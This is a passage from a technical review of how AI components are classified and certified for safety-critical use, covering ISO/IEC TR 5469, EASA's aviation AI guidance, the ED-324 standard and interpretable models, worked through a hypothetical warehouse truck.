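| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because designers have isolated it and limited its behaviour | A battery forecast that runs in its own sandbox |

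The letters are only a rough guide to how much safety depends on the AI. For A2, TR 5469 notes that a diagnostic may be critical to safety or a minor contributor among many, and that the evaluation can change accordingly.

Even the line between C and D can be hard to draw. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the scheme to refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. Neural networks estimate how fast gas is leaking, and a Gaussian process forecasts where it will spread. Operators see the forecast with its confidence bounds. A separate conventional system shuts everything down when the gas reaches the concentration at which it can burn.

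Flehmig and colleagues put the forecast at level D because the shutdown system doesn't depend on it. But they also want operators to use the forecast to act early and avoid a shutdown, which would change how often the shutdown system has to act. TR 5469 gives a change in the demand on a safety system as its example of level C, so C looks like the better fit. The difference matters because level D exempts a technology from most of what follows.

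### Technology classes and the combined table

The second axis, the AI technology class, describes how far known methods can show that a technology has the required safety properties. TR 5469 includes a flowchart for determining the class. The definitions themselves come down to these questions:

1. Can engineers develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards? If so, it is Class I.
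2. If not, can they identify additional requirements and methods that would supply the missing properties and reduce the risk enough? If so, it is Class II.
3. If they can't, it is Class III.

A table then combines the two axes:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing concepts plus an appropriate set of further requirements | No suitable set of methods known when ISO and IEC published the report |
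| D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

At level D, the class makes no difference because the safety case depends on isolating the model so that nothing it does can affect the safety function. Engineers can demonstrate this isolation by ordinary means, so designers can use even a model that nobody understands.

In the table, learning in service is also possible only at level D. Models at every other level must finish learning during development. TR 5469 warns in its introduction that each update moves the model further from the version that engineers tested. A later passage is less strict and calls only for very careful consideration before anyone uses such systems at levels A to C. An assessor will probably follow the table because it is more specific.

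### Why one system can contain several classes

Each element is classified separately, and even a single neural network has several elements: the weights, the code libraries that do the arithmetic, the compilers that translate the model into machine code, and the processor that runs it. A C++ library is Class I because an assessor can review it under IEC 61508-3 like any other software. TR 5469 puts the deep-learning model that uses the library in Class II or III.

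In Annex A, TR 5469 goes through the technique tables of IEC 61508-3 and comments on each row. Several comments distinguish between the general-purpose code and the model:

| Technique | General-purpose code, such as libraries | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding standards, such as limits on pointers and recursion | Applicable | Very difficult |
| Tracing software requirements to system requirements | Applicable as usual | Sometimes difficult, because nobody can list every way a pedestrian might look, for example in a wheelchair |
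| 100% structural coverage | Applicable | Applicable to the code that describes the model, but less informative |
| Limits on module size | Applicable | Needs a new measure, such as the number of nodes, connections or layers |

Annex A's entry on stateless design is unconvincing. It rejects stateless design, in which software keeps no memory from one step to the next, as inappropriate for AI elements, without giving a reason. But an ordinary image classifier with frozen weights is stateless, because it processes each picture separately and keeps no memory of earlier ones.

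The tools can differ in the same way. Engineers might train a model in TensorFlow, an off-the-shelf package that would be difficult to certify, and then convert it to run on TensorRT, which TR 5469 describes as certified. A buyer offered "certified AI software" should therefore ask which element the certificate covers, because certifying the library that runs a model doesn't show that the model itself is good.

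### How a learned model can reach Class I

Machine learning does not automatically put a model in Class II. TR 5469 separates the form of a model, such as a linear function, from its parameters, the numbers that fit it to a task. If engineers choose the parameters by hand, the parameters reflect what they know, and an assessor can review that knowledge in the usual way. This is often feasible for simple linear functions and sets of logical rules, which are then Class I.

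Learned parameters can qualify too if engineers analyse and verify them afterwards. Suppose an algorithm fits a line to the truck's braking tests and finds that the truck needs 0.8 metres to stop when empty and another 0.3 metres for each tonne of load. Engineers can compare both numbers with the physics of the brakes and with new tests. If the numbers agree with both, engineers can write the formula into the specification as ordinary engineering knowledge, even though an algorithm found it.

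This only works while people can understand the parameters, which they usually can't in a deep network. TR 5469 warns that even decision trees quickly become too complex to follow in real applications, and mentions tools that simplify them enough for experts to review. Nobody can therefore assign one class to a whole family of techniques. A small tree may be Class I and a much larger one Class II, and the small tree counts as Class I only after someone has checked it.

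### From properties to acceptance criteria

Class II technology needs "an appropriate set of requirements". TR 5469 gives a procedure for deriving them, called the three-stage realisation principle. The stages are data acquisition, knowledge induction (training and contributions from human experts) and the processing of new inputs into outputs. For each stage, engineers choose the properties they want, turn each property into specific questions, find methods for answering them, and set criteria for accepting the results.

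They then need an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable under a rule that doesn't depend on the technology. One such rule, ALARP, requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Another, the French GAMAB principle, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones.

In *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a presentation on the draft, Egawa and Mariani (2022) apply these steps to one property, verifiability. One question it raises is how to assess a network's performance. Engineers first define a correct output and the range of inputs they will evaluate. They can then measure performance for individual pixels, whole images, sequences of images and the full dataset.

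TR 5469 works through a similar case for a driverless vehicle that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network estimates distances from camera images. Conventional software turns the estimates into a three-dimensional view, checks it for a safety violation and stops the motor if it finds one. The network is at level A1 because its output can lead to a stop without anyone's approval. It is in Class II because, according to TR 5469, methods are available for each property, although the report sets out only part of the analysis.

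The criteria in this example are thin. To establish that verification is complete, they require only a test plan, a stopping rule fixed in advance and an analysis of how the process could fail. They don't specify a number of images or an acceptable error rate, so an assessor could confirm that engineers had followed every step and still not know whether the vehicle was safe enough.

Another example, a car's camera system, gives more detail about data. Two people label each image independently, and a third labels a random 10% as a further check. This helps an assessor judge the labels, but the example doesn't specify how often the finished network may miss a pedestrian.

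The procedure still helps find omissions. If the truck's engineers plan to test for changes in lighting but have no criterion for passing, they will notice at the last step.

### Classifying the truck

The truck's three learned components come out quite differently:

| Component | Usage level | Class of the learned part | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking tree | A1 | Class I, once engineers have checked all its answers | Existing standards apply |
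| Person detector | A1 | Class II, or Class III if the available methods don't reduce the risk enough | Needs further requirements, or has no accepted route |
| Route planner | C | Class II or III | The same as the detector, unless designers can justify level D |

The braking tree is at level A1 because it directly affects when the truck brakes. With 20 leaves, it can still be Class I, because engineers can check every answer against braking tests. If they let it grow to 5,000 leaves, they could no longer justify Class I unless they found another way to verify the tree.

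TR 5469's warehouse example gives some support for putting the person detector in Class II, but the comparison is imperfect. Engineers can check each pixel in that example against the true distance to a shelf, measured by laser, but no instrument measures whether something is a person. TR 5469 also puts the network in its car example in Class II, and that example does concern pedestrians. Class II is therefore defensible for the detector, provided its engineers can name methods for each property and show that these methods reduce the risk enough.

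The route planner never operates the brake, but its routes affect demand, as at level C, because they determine how often the truck meets people. If an assessor also puts the planner in Class III, the table offers no way to approve it, even though the planner has much less direct control over safety than the tree.

The designers can use ordinary code to confine the planner to permitted aisles and speeds, and can design the brake on the assumption that someone may step out at every corner. Even the worst permitted route would then stay within what the brake was designed to handle. They could therefore argue for level D, where the planner's class no longer matters and the planner could even keep learning in service.

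### How much weight the scheme can bear

TR 5469 is informative, so nobody can comply with it as they would with a standard. Its table is only "an example" of a classification. Flehmig and colleagues call it an initial guide that leaves gaps without recommendations. An assessor may find the scheme sensible and still not treat a component's class as a reason to accept it.

The boundary between Classes II and III is the least certain part of the classification. Two assessors reviewing the truck's detector might agree that the engineers have a dataset specification, robust training and a run-time monitor. One might choose Class II on that basis, while the other chooses Class III because they see no proof that the detector misses people rarely enough. Both could cite the definitions, because Class II requires methods that achieve "the necessary risk reduction", but TR 5469 does not specify how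 much evidence is needed to show this.

The necessary reduction also depends on the integrity level, which isn't in the table. A technology's class therefore depends partly on how it is used. The same network might be Class II in a SIL 1 function and Class III in a SIL 3 function.

An annex to TR 5469 partly fills this gap by suggesting measures for low, middle and high requirements. For robustness, it suggests standard precautions such as regularisation at the low level, adds adversarial training at the middle level, and adds an estimate of how far an input can change before the answer changes at the high level.

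The middle requirements for data coverage include having examples of every pair of important conditions. If the detector's engineers consider four postures, three light levels and three kinds of clothing, there are 36 combinations, but 12 well-chosen ones contain every pair. The annex takes these measures from earlier guidance and does not link them to particular SILs, so assessors would still have to decide which set applies.

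Whether a technique belongs in Class III also depends on when it is assessed. An unchanged network could move to Class II if someone published a better verification method. This is reasonable, since the class describes what engineers can demonstrate. But a classification from 2024 may be out of date, and it is hard to check unless it names the methods the assessor considered.

### The successor and the revision of IEC 61508

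ISO and IEC are turning this material into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will contain requirements. *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1*, the original proposal as posted by Britain's standards body, BSI, says the specification is needed because the general safety standards don't deal comprehensively with AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt.

ISO/IEC cancelled the plan for a single document on 6 May 2024 and registered Part 1 as a new project the same day. There are now three parts. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 contains guidance, and Part 3 will give examples of application. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, states that engineers should use Part 1 together with the relevant functional safety standards. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series.

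All three parts of TS 22440 follow TR 5469 in covering AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a development tool. IEC closed a round of voting and comments on Part 3 in April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still listed TS 22440 as a committee draft in October 2026.

The revision of IEC 61508 is further along and will give the classes a more official role. The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* includes Class I software, and Class II software if engineers also meet the additional requirements of TS 22440, but not Class III software. Hardware running any of the three classes can have an integrity level, so a processor's SIL rating will not be evidence for a Class III network running on it. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a 2025 draft of the definitions,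 adds entries for these "software technology classes". The row on AI for fault correction is also under review, according to TR 5469.

The final vote on Part 1 of the new edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). IEC had registered the software part for formal approval in June. The 61508 Association, an industry group that contributes to the revision, gives an expected publication date of early 2027 in *Standards Development*. If TS 22440 isn't ready by then, the truck's makers could use the new edition for the braking tree, but the requirements it relies on for the detector would still be in draft.

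## Sorting systems by their authority and asking for evidence in proportion

TR 5469 grades a technology by how well existing safety methods apply to it, while European aviation regulators start with what the system will do. A neural network that suggests cruising altitudes needs much less evidence than it would if it flew the aircraft, because the pilot can ignore a bad suggestion. On this view, a regulator should look at what a system may decide, how much harm a wrong decision could do and how good the evidence is, and leave the choice of technique to the applicant. Such rules also don't need rewriting whenever researchers invent a new technique.

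The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed the approach in a series of concept papers, which set out what it expects of applicants while there are no binding rules. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for rules, which it presents as its response to the EU's AI Act. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed in June 2026.

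### What the system may decide

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) divides AI systems into four levels by how the system and its user share the work. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on Proposed Issue 03, explains the sub-levels. The examples for Levels 1 and 2 below come from 120magl's article for drone pilots, *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*.

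| AI level | What the AI may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gather and analyse information, with no user and no link to a decision | Software that organises engine recordings in the background |
| 1A | Improve what a person perceives | Enhanced weather radar |
| 1B | Help a person choose a decision or action | Route suggestions |
| 2A | Act automatically towards the user's goal, while the user supervises and can override it | Autopilot adjustments |
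| 2B | Share a goal and a picture of the situation with the user, who can still override it | Several air traffic control tasks, with a controller overseeing them |
| 3A | Decide and act with full authority, while a remote person steps in after an alert | A delivery drone with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | Decide and act with no human involved | The same drone with no supervisor |

The harm a system can do depends on its function as well as its authority. A Level 1 display that draws the runway in the wrong place could lead a pilot to fly into the ground in fog, while a Level 3 system that dims the cabin lights can hardly hurt anyone. Engineers therefore also assign a development assurance level (DAL) based on the worst effect of a failure: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no effect on safety. Air traffic systems have a similar scale.

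Every applicant starts with a full analysis of the system and its safety, security and ethical risks. The two grades together then determine what further evidence is needed. For example, the makers of a route adviser at Level 1B and DAL D need a modest amount of evidence about the model and must show that pilots understand its suggestions. If a bad suggestion could have major effects, the DAL rises to C and the makers need more evidence about the data and the model. If the system starts changing the route itself, it moves to Level 2A, and the makers must also show that pilots notice its mistakes and can override them in time.

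The human is the weak point in this scheme. A pilot who has accepted 500 good suggestions will probably accept the 501st without much thought, so a system classified as Level 1B can have close to Level 2 authority in practice. EASA warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, objects to the authority levels themselves. It wants humans to remain the only decision-makers and opposes rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. This position would rule out much of Level 2. The association is right to worry about handing over authority, but keeping humans as the only decision-makers would not protect a pilot who simply follows the machine's advice.

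### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

An assessor can't trace a learned model's behaviour from requirements to code, so EASA asks for learning assurance, which is evidence about data, training and generalisation. The agency's definition, quoted by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, requires applicants to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough to new inputs and tolerate disturbances.

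Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from system requirements to code, then up the right side, testing each level against the matching requirements. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. For the warehouse truck's person detector, the steps would look like this:

1. **Operational design domain.** Engineers first describe how people will use the truck and the conditions in the warehouse. They then derive a more detailed domain for the model, including light levels, distances, postures and dirt on the lens. The evidence is a list of these parameters with their ranges.
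2. **Data requirements.** Engineers specify how complete, accurate and representative the images must be, and how to label them. They collect the images, divide them into training, validation and test sets, and check each set against the specification. This produces the datasets, records of where every image came from and a report on the checks.
3. **Training.** Engineers choose a type of model and a measure of performance, then train and tune the model. They keep records that connect each version of the model to its data and settings, so that an investigator can later find out how a faulty version came about.
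4. **Verification of the model.** Engineers test the frozen model on images that played no part in its development. The report covers its error rate, its reaction to small changes in the image, its behaviour across the whole domain and a numerical estimate of how well it generalises.
5. **Implementation.** The truck's processor is much smaller than the computers used for training, so engineers may have to convert the network, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. They document each change and show that it didn't make the model worse. Ordinary software and hardware standards apply to the code and the processor.
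6. **Verification on the target hardware.** Engineers repeat the tests on the truck's own processor, connected to its camera and brake. The evidence is a set of results that match those of the trained model, along with measurements of how fast it runs.

The last two steps are easy to underrate. Suppose the trained detector gets 12 of 10,000 test images wrong and the converted one gets 40 wrong. The truck now has a worse detector than the one its engineers verified, even though no requirement has changed and every line of code may be correct. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can't find such differences by checking the software and hardware separately, so they have to test the integrated system. If the processor later changes, engineers must reassess which evidence still holds.

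EASA also prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training tools. Applicants need to qualify those tools, or show that they are trustworthy, only if they want to use the training process as evidence. Otherwise their argument depends on the frozen model and its tests.

The methods for many of these steps are less settled than the objectives. Issue 02 suggests means of compliance only "where practicable" and leaves the rest to research projects, early certification projects and industry standards.

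### Where technique comes back in

A regulator that cared only about authority and evidence would accept any technique with good enough evidence. In practice, the documents limit both the techniques and the severity of failure they will consider:

| Document | Techniques | Limit on criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 (2024) | Mainly supervised learning, completed before release | At first, no learned components with parts at DAL A or B |
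| NPA 2025-07 (2025) | Supervised and unsupervised learning | No systems whose failure could be catastrophic |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft industry standard) | Supervised learning, completed before release | DAL C or lower |

NPA 2025-07 covers only Levels 1 and 2. According to 120magl, it also excludes learning in service, systems with a high safety impact that combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning, and AI verification tools whose results no human checks independently. EASA told Halldale that it chose this scope to let innovation develop within manageable limits. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency plans to extend the rules later to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI.

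According to EASA (2026), the proposed Issue 03 of its guidance already adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, and also discusses language models. An applicant with a reinforcement-learning system can therefore read EASA's thinking, but has no proposed rules to follow.

Britain's military regulator, the MAA (2025), similarly recommends that early applications use suitable training methods, such as supervised learning on large, high-quality datasets, and then keep the model fixed within a defined domain. It adds that designers can arrange the surrounding system so that the AI is less critical.

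Technique therefore matters a great deal in deciding whether a system is eligible for EASA's process. Bezzecchi and colleagues fairly call EASA's position "technologically neutral but pragmatically conservative", though it is neutral only once an applicant has chosen an accepted technique. The restriction makes sense because each step of the W-shaped process assumes that engineers can collect representative data and compare the model's answers with correct ones. They can do both in supervised learning, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own data, and often no single answer is correct.

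### Credit for making flying safer

Proposed Issue 03 could also reduce the evidence required for some systems. Certifiers normally consider what happens when a system fails and give no credit for accidents it prevents. Under the proposed "net safety benefit", an AI system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. According to the essay on Issue 03, the credit can't apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take a system below a fixed floor, and a dedicated EASA board would judge each case.

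Suppose a learned warning system would prevent ten collisions for every one it caused. If it must meet DAL C and its maker can't afford the evidence that level requires, pilots will fly without it and the collisions it would have prevented will happen. Lowering the requirement to DAL D might therefore save lives.

The ten-to-one ratio depends on how well the model performs, but a lower assurance level means less evidence about that. If the estimate is wrong, the credit may go to a system that didn't deserve it. Independent data would help, and Issue 03 also proposes gathering data through "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real operations. If crews don't act on its output, a year of recorded warnings could show how many were correct before anyone reduced the assurance level. EASA should probably make such evidence a condition of the credit.

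None of this is final. Comments on NPA 2025-07 were originally due on 10 February 2026, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the consultation closed in March and that EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas such as airworthiness and air traffic management. The consultation on Issue 03 closed on 12 August, and EASA still called Issue 03 a proposed issue in September.

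### The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983

EASA's objectives allow for an industry standard that explains how to meet them. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has been working on one since 2019. EUROCAE numbers the standard ED-324, and SAE numbers it ARP6983.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, explains that the standard is centered on the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. Engineers treat the constituent as a single unit. For the truck, it would include the detector and the code that resizes each camera image before the network receives it. If engineers verified only the network, they could miss a resizing error that removes distant people from the image.

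ED-324 fits between the existing standards. Engineers still do the usual hazard assessment first, and if it puts the constituent above DAL C, they can't use ED-324. At DAL C or below, the severity of a failure determines which objectives apply. The first issue doesn't cover information security or human factors.

Progress has been slow. The first American ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but its page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

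The limits of ED-324 and NPA 2025-07 may not match. 120magl lists assurance levels AL 2 to AL 6 in EASA's proposal, while the presentation on ED-324 equates AL 3 with DAL C. If EASA uses the same scale, its rules would admit some systems one level more critical than the standard covers. The makers of those systems would have to satisfy the rules without an agreed industry method for doing so.

### Similar routes outside aviation

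Bezzecchi and colleagues name two earlier schemes that influenced ED-324. The University of York's AMLAS guidance (2021) covers autonomous systems in any industry. Engineers following it derive a model's requirements from the hazards of the whole system and add to a written safety argument at each stage of development. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires makers of autonomous products to present a safety case and lists what it must address. The standard doesn't prescribe a technique or set pass/fail criteria for the vehicle.

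The car industry's ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), is closer to the W-shaped process. Under it, engineers derive safety requirements for the AI system before selecting a technology, then address data, verification, safety analysis and monitoring in the field. The specification also covers retraining and renewed approval after release, and has separate guidance on requirements for supervised learning.

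None of the three has a close equivalent to EASA's AI levels. AMLAS and UL 4600 leave the justification for a system's authority to the safety argument. This suits a driverless truck, which has full authority from the start, but it gives an assessor fewer fixed criteria for rejecting a weak argument.

### Careful work and safe models

The main doubt about learning assurance is whether it shows that a model is safe or only that its developers were careful. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has raised this doubt about the draft of ED-324, which it thinks puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the model used in flight.

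Conventional software certification also depends on process, but an assessor can trace each behaviour of the software to a requirement. For learned models, EASA instead uses the operational design domain, which the essay on Issue 03 describes as a "proxy" for traceability. It is a weak proxy, because an assessor who knows that an image was within the declared range of light levels knows that the truck was operating as intended, but not that the detector's answer was right.

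Engineers can strengthen the proxy by testing throughout the domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence of no safety gaps in the domain, and suggests dividing the domain into small cells (hypercubes) to check how much data each contains. The number of cells quickly becomes unmanageable. With five light levels, four postures, six kinds of clothing, ten distances, eight camera angles and five degrees of obstruction, the truck's domain has 48,000 cells. At 30 images per cell, the engineers need 1.44 million images. If they add four floor surfaces and five load heights, they need 28.8 million. Even then, the detector could fail on an image that falls between two it handled correctly, or because of a condition nobody listed.

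The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the model itself and show that the deployed system meets them. The requirements would cover how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones, how it behaves inside and outside its domain, its expected error on new inputs, the confidence in each output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover every valid input.

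This disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the W-shaped process already includes tests of the finished model and EASA's definition mentions a specified level of performance. An assessor also needs both kinds of evidence. If some of the detector's test images were also in its training set, its score would be too good, and the assessor could find out why only from careful records of the data. Careful records can't make up for a bad score, though, and two teams could complete all six steps with equal care and end up with detectors that miss 0.1% and 3% of people. To judge whether either detector is good enough, the assessor would need a performance requirement based on the truck's hazards.

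The presentation on ED-324 blurs this last point when it calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Performance at a threshold is dependability, not safety, and the threshold could be wrong.

The regulators' limits are the best guide to how much confidence the process deserves. The committee behind ED-324, which includes regulators, could not agree on initial guidance for DAL A or B, so the standard stops at DAL C. That limit would be hard to explain if a careful process were enough to show that a model was safe.

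### Placing the truck

EASA doesn't regulate warehouse trucks, but applying its scheme to one shows how differently it treats the three components from TR 5469:

| Component | AI level | Worst effect of a failure | Position under NPA 2025-07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person detector | 3B, since nobody could correct it in time | The truck kills someone | Excluded by authority, and probably by criticality |
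| Braking tree | 3B, for the same reason | The truck brakes too late and kills someone | The same |
| Route planner | 3A with a supervisor who responds to alerts, otherwise 3B | Mostly delays, if the brake and speed limits work independently | Excluded by authority and technique |

The detector would have a better chance of approval if the designers gave it less authority. A conventional laser scanner could trigger the emergency stop, and the detector could slow the truck early when it detects someone in the distance. If the detector missed someone, the result would then be a harder stop instead of a death, as long as the scanner worked. EASA doesn't lower a learned component's assurance level just because it is part of a larger system, so the designers would have to show this in the safety assessment. The detector would still act without a human, so they would have to consult Proposed Issue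 03, which covers Level 3.

The planner's makers would also need Issue 03, since it covers both Level 3 and reinforcement learning. Their evidence could be fairly light, because the planner can do little harm. This is more sensible than TR 5469, under which a planner in Class III cannot be approved unless the designers can justify usage level D.

The braking tree fares worst under EASA's scheme, where it gets the same treatment as a deep network with the same authority, even though it can be Class I under TR 5469. Its makers, unlike the deep network's, could reasonably argue that once they have checked its 20 answers and coded them by hand, it is ordinary software and no longer belongs in the scheme.

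## Choosing models that engineers can read

The makers of the braking tree can call it ordinary software only because a person can read all of it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that models for high-stakes uses should normally be like this. She calls such models interpretable, meaning that their designers have limited their form so that people can follow how they reach an output. The common alternative is to train an opaque model and explain it afterwards.

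### The case against explaining opaque models

An explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin points out that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one could replace the original. If the two models agree 90% of the time, a reviewer can't tell whether a given case is among the 10% where they differ.

An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The linear model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS may have used only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. An explanation of the truck's person detector could similarly mislead engineers by attributing detections to hard hats when the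 network was responding to the bright lamps in the aisles where people wear the hats.

People usually accept an opaque model for its accuracy. Rudin argues that many different models often fit a finite dataset almost equally well, and that when this set of models (the "Rashomon set") is large, it probably contains one that people can read. This is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Rudin's own applications were mostly in medicine, criminal justice, energy and credit, where each input has a meaning of its own, unlike a camera pixel.

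Rudin suggests that, for some high-stakes decisions, regulators could ban opaque models whenever a readable model performs as well. A milder rule would require makers to report how well readable models performed. An assessor could ask the truck's engineers for that comparison today.

### How readable models reach an output

A sparse linear score adds up points for a few facts. Rudin's example predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It adds one point for each of four conditions, such as two or more earlier arrests, and subtracts one for people aged 40 or over. A score of 1 means a 50% risk and a score of 2 means 73.1%. A reviewer can recompute any result, check that each item changes the risk in a sensible direction, and see which facts the score leaves out.

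A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits gives the answer. Rudin reports a three-rule list that, on data from one Florida county, is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A reviewer can soon see that the list oddly predicts an arrest for a 21-year-old woman with three prior offences but not for a 20-year-old woman with the same record.

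The algorithm behind this list, CORELS, balances errors against length:

$$\min_f \left( \text{share of training examples that } f \text{ gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f \right)$$

If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, although CORELS solved this case in under a minute. Older tree algorithms choose one condition at a time and, according to Rudin, may use 200 conditions when five would be enough.

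### A braking-distance tree worked by hand

Suppose engineers build a very small version of the braking tree from eight tests at the truck's normal speed:

| Load | Braking distance, dry floor | Braking distance, wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 tonnes | 0.8 m | 1.2 m |
| 1 tonne | 1.1 m | 1.7 m |
| 2 tonnes | 1.4 m | 2.2 m |
| 3 tonnes | 1.7 m | 2.7 m |

The algorithm tries each way of splitting the tests into two groups and adds up the squared differences between each distance and its group's average. Without a split, the total is 2.68. Splitting by floor reduces it to 1.70, and splitting by load at 1.5 tonnes reduces it to 1.40, so the load split wins. The best second split in each half is by floor. The finished tree has four leaves, each of which outputs the average of its two tests:

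| Leaf | Tree's output | Longest distance in the tests | Distance needed at the leaf's heaviest load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 tonnes, dry | 0.95 m | 1.1 m | about 1.25 m |
| Up to 1.5 tonnes, wet | 1.45 m | 1.7 m | about 1.95 m |
| Over 1.5 tonnes, dry | 1.55 m | 1.7 m | 1.7 m |
| Over 1.5 tonnes, wet | 2.45 m | 2.7 m | 2.7 m |

A reviewer can find two faults here without running the truck. First, averages are the wrong output for a safety function. With three tonnes on a wet floor, the truck needs 2.7 metres and the tree allows 2.45. The engineers could use the longest distance in each leaf instead. Second, even that isn't enough in the two lighter leaves, because nobody tested a load of 1.5 tonnes. If distance rises steadily with load, a truck carrying 1.5 tonnes on a wet floor needs about 25 cm more than the longest test in its leaf. The reviewer can therefore ask for two particular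 tests, at 1.5 tonnes on each floor. (A safety factor of 1.5 would cover both faults, but engineers need that reserve for problems they don't know about.)

A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each input its own curve and adds the results. For the braking tests, this means:

$$\text{braking distance} = c + g(\text{load}) + h(\text{floor})$$

Here *c* is a constant, and the algorithm learns *g* and *h* from the data. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) explains that a GAM is more accurate than a linear model because its curves can take any shape, and that people can read the curves one at a time because the inputs don't interact. A reviewer could plot the load curve and see whether it ever dips.

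In the braking tests, though, the inputs interact. Each tonne adds 0.3 metres on a dry floor and 0.5 metres on a wet one. An additive model must use a single figure for both floors, and the best fit is 0.4. It predicts 2.55 metres for three tonnes on a wet floor, which is 15 cm too short. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a modern kind of GAM, can fix this with a joint term for load and floor, which a reviewer can still inspect as a small table or heat map.

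### When readable parts don't make a readable model

A reviewer can't check a tree ensemble's possible answers one by one because there can be too many. Two trees with four leaves each can produce up to 16 combinations of leaves, and 100 such trees up to 4¹⁰⁰, although many of those combinations can't occur. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, no efficient method can explain ensembles in general, even if every member is small. Ensembles of a few trees can still be explained efficiently, but ensembles of even a few linear models can't.

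Whether engineers can read an ensemble model depends on how its parts combine. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) uses ensemble techniques, but each part depends on only one or two inputs, so the parts add up to a few curves that people can read.

A model with few parameters can also mislead. "Brake if the person score is above 0.7" has one parameter, but nobody can interpret the rule if the score comes from a deep network. Inputs that occur together cause another problem. If the warehouse moves heavy loads mainly across a wet loading dock, a model could attribute the longer stopping distances to the load or to the water and fit the data equally well. A model that wrongly attributes them to the load will underestimate the stopping distance for a light load on a wet floor. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that GAMs with similar accuracy can display different patterns, so a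 plausible curve doesn't prove a physical cause.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, criticise researchers who declare a class of models interpretable and then optimise within it. They ask whether all models in such a class are equally interpretable and whether all applications have the same needs. A certifier would do better to test whether reviewers can find faults planted in the model, such as a decision-tree leaf that outputs a distance 25 cm too short.

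### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

After-the-fact explanation methods leave the opaque model in place. A local approximation method, such as LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each and fits a simple model to these results. The simple model applies only near that input.

Feature attribution divides one prediction among the inputs. SHAP, a common method, averages the change that each input makes over every order in which the inputs could become known. The small tree is enough to show how this works. Its average output is 1.6 metres. For a heavy load alone, the average is 2.0 metres, for a wet floor alone it is 1.95, and for both it is 2.45. The load's share is therefore

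$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(2.0 - 1.6) + (2.45 - 1.95)\right] = 0.45 \text{ m}$$

The same calculation attributes 0.40 metres to the floor, and the two shares add up to exactly the 0.85 metres above average. But they don't show that 2.45 metres is too short, which the reviewer found by reading the tree.

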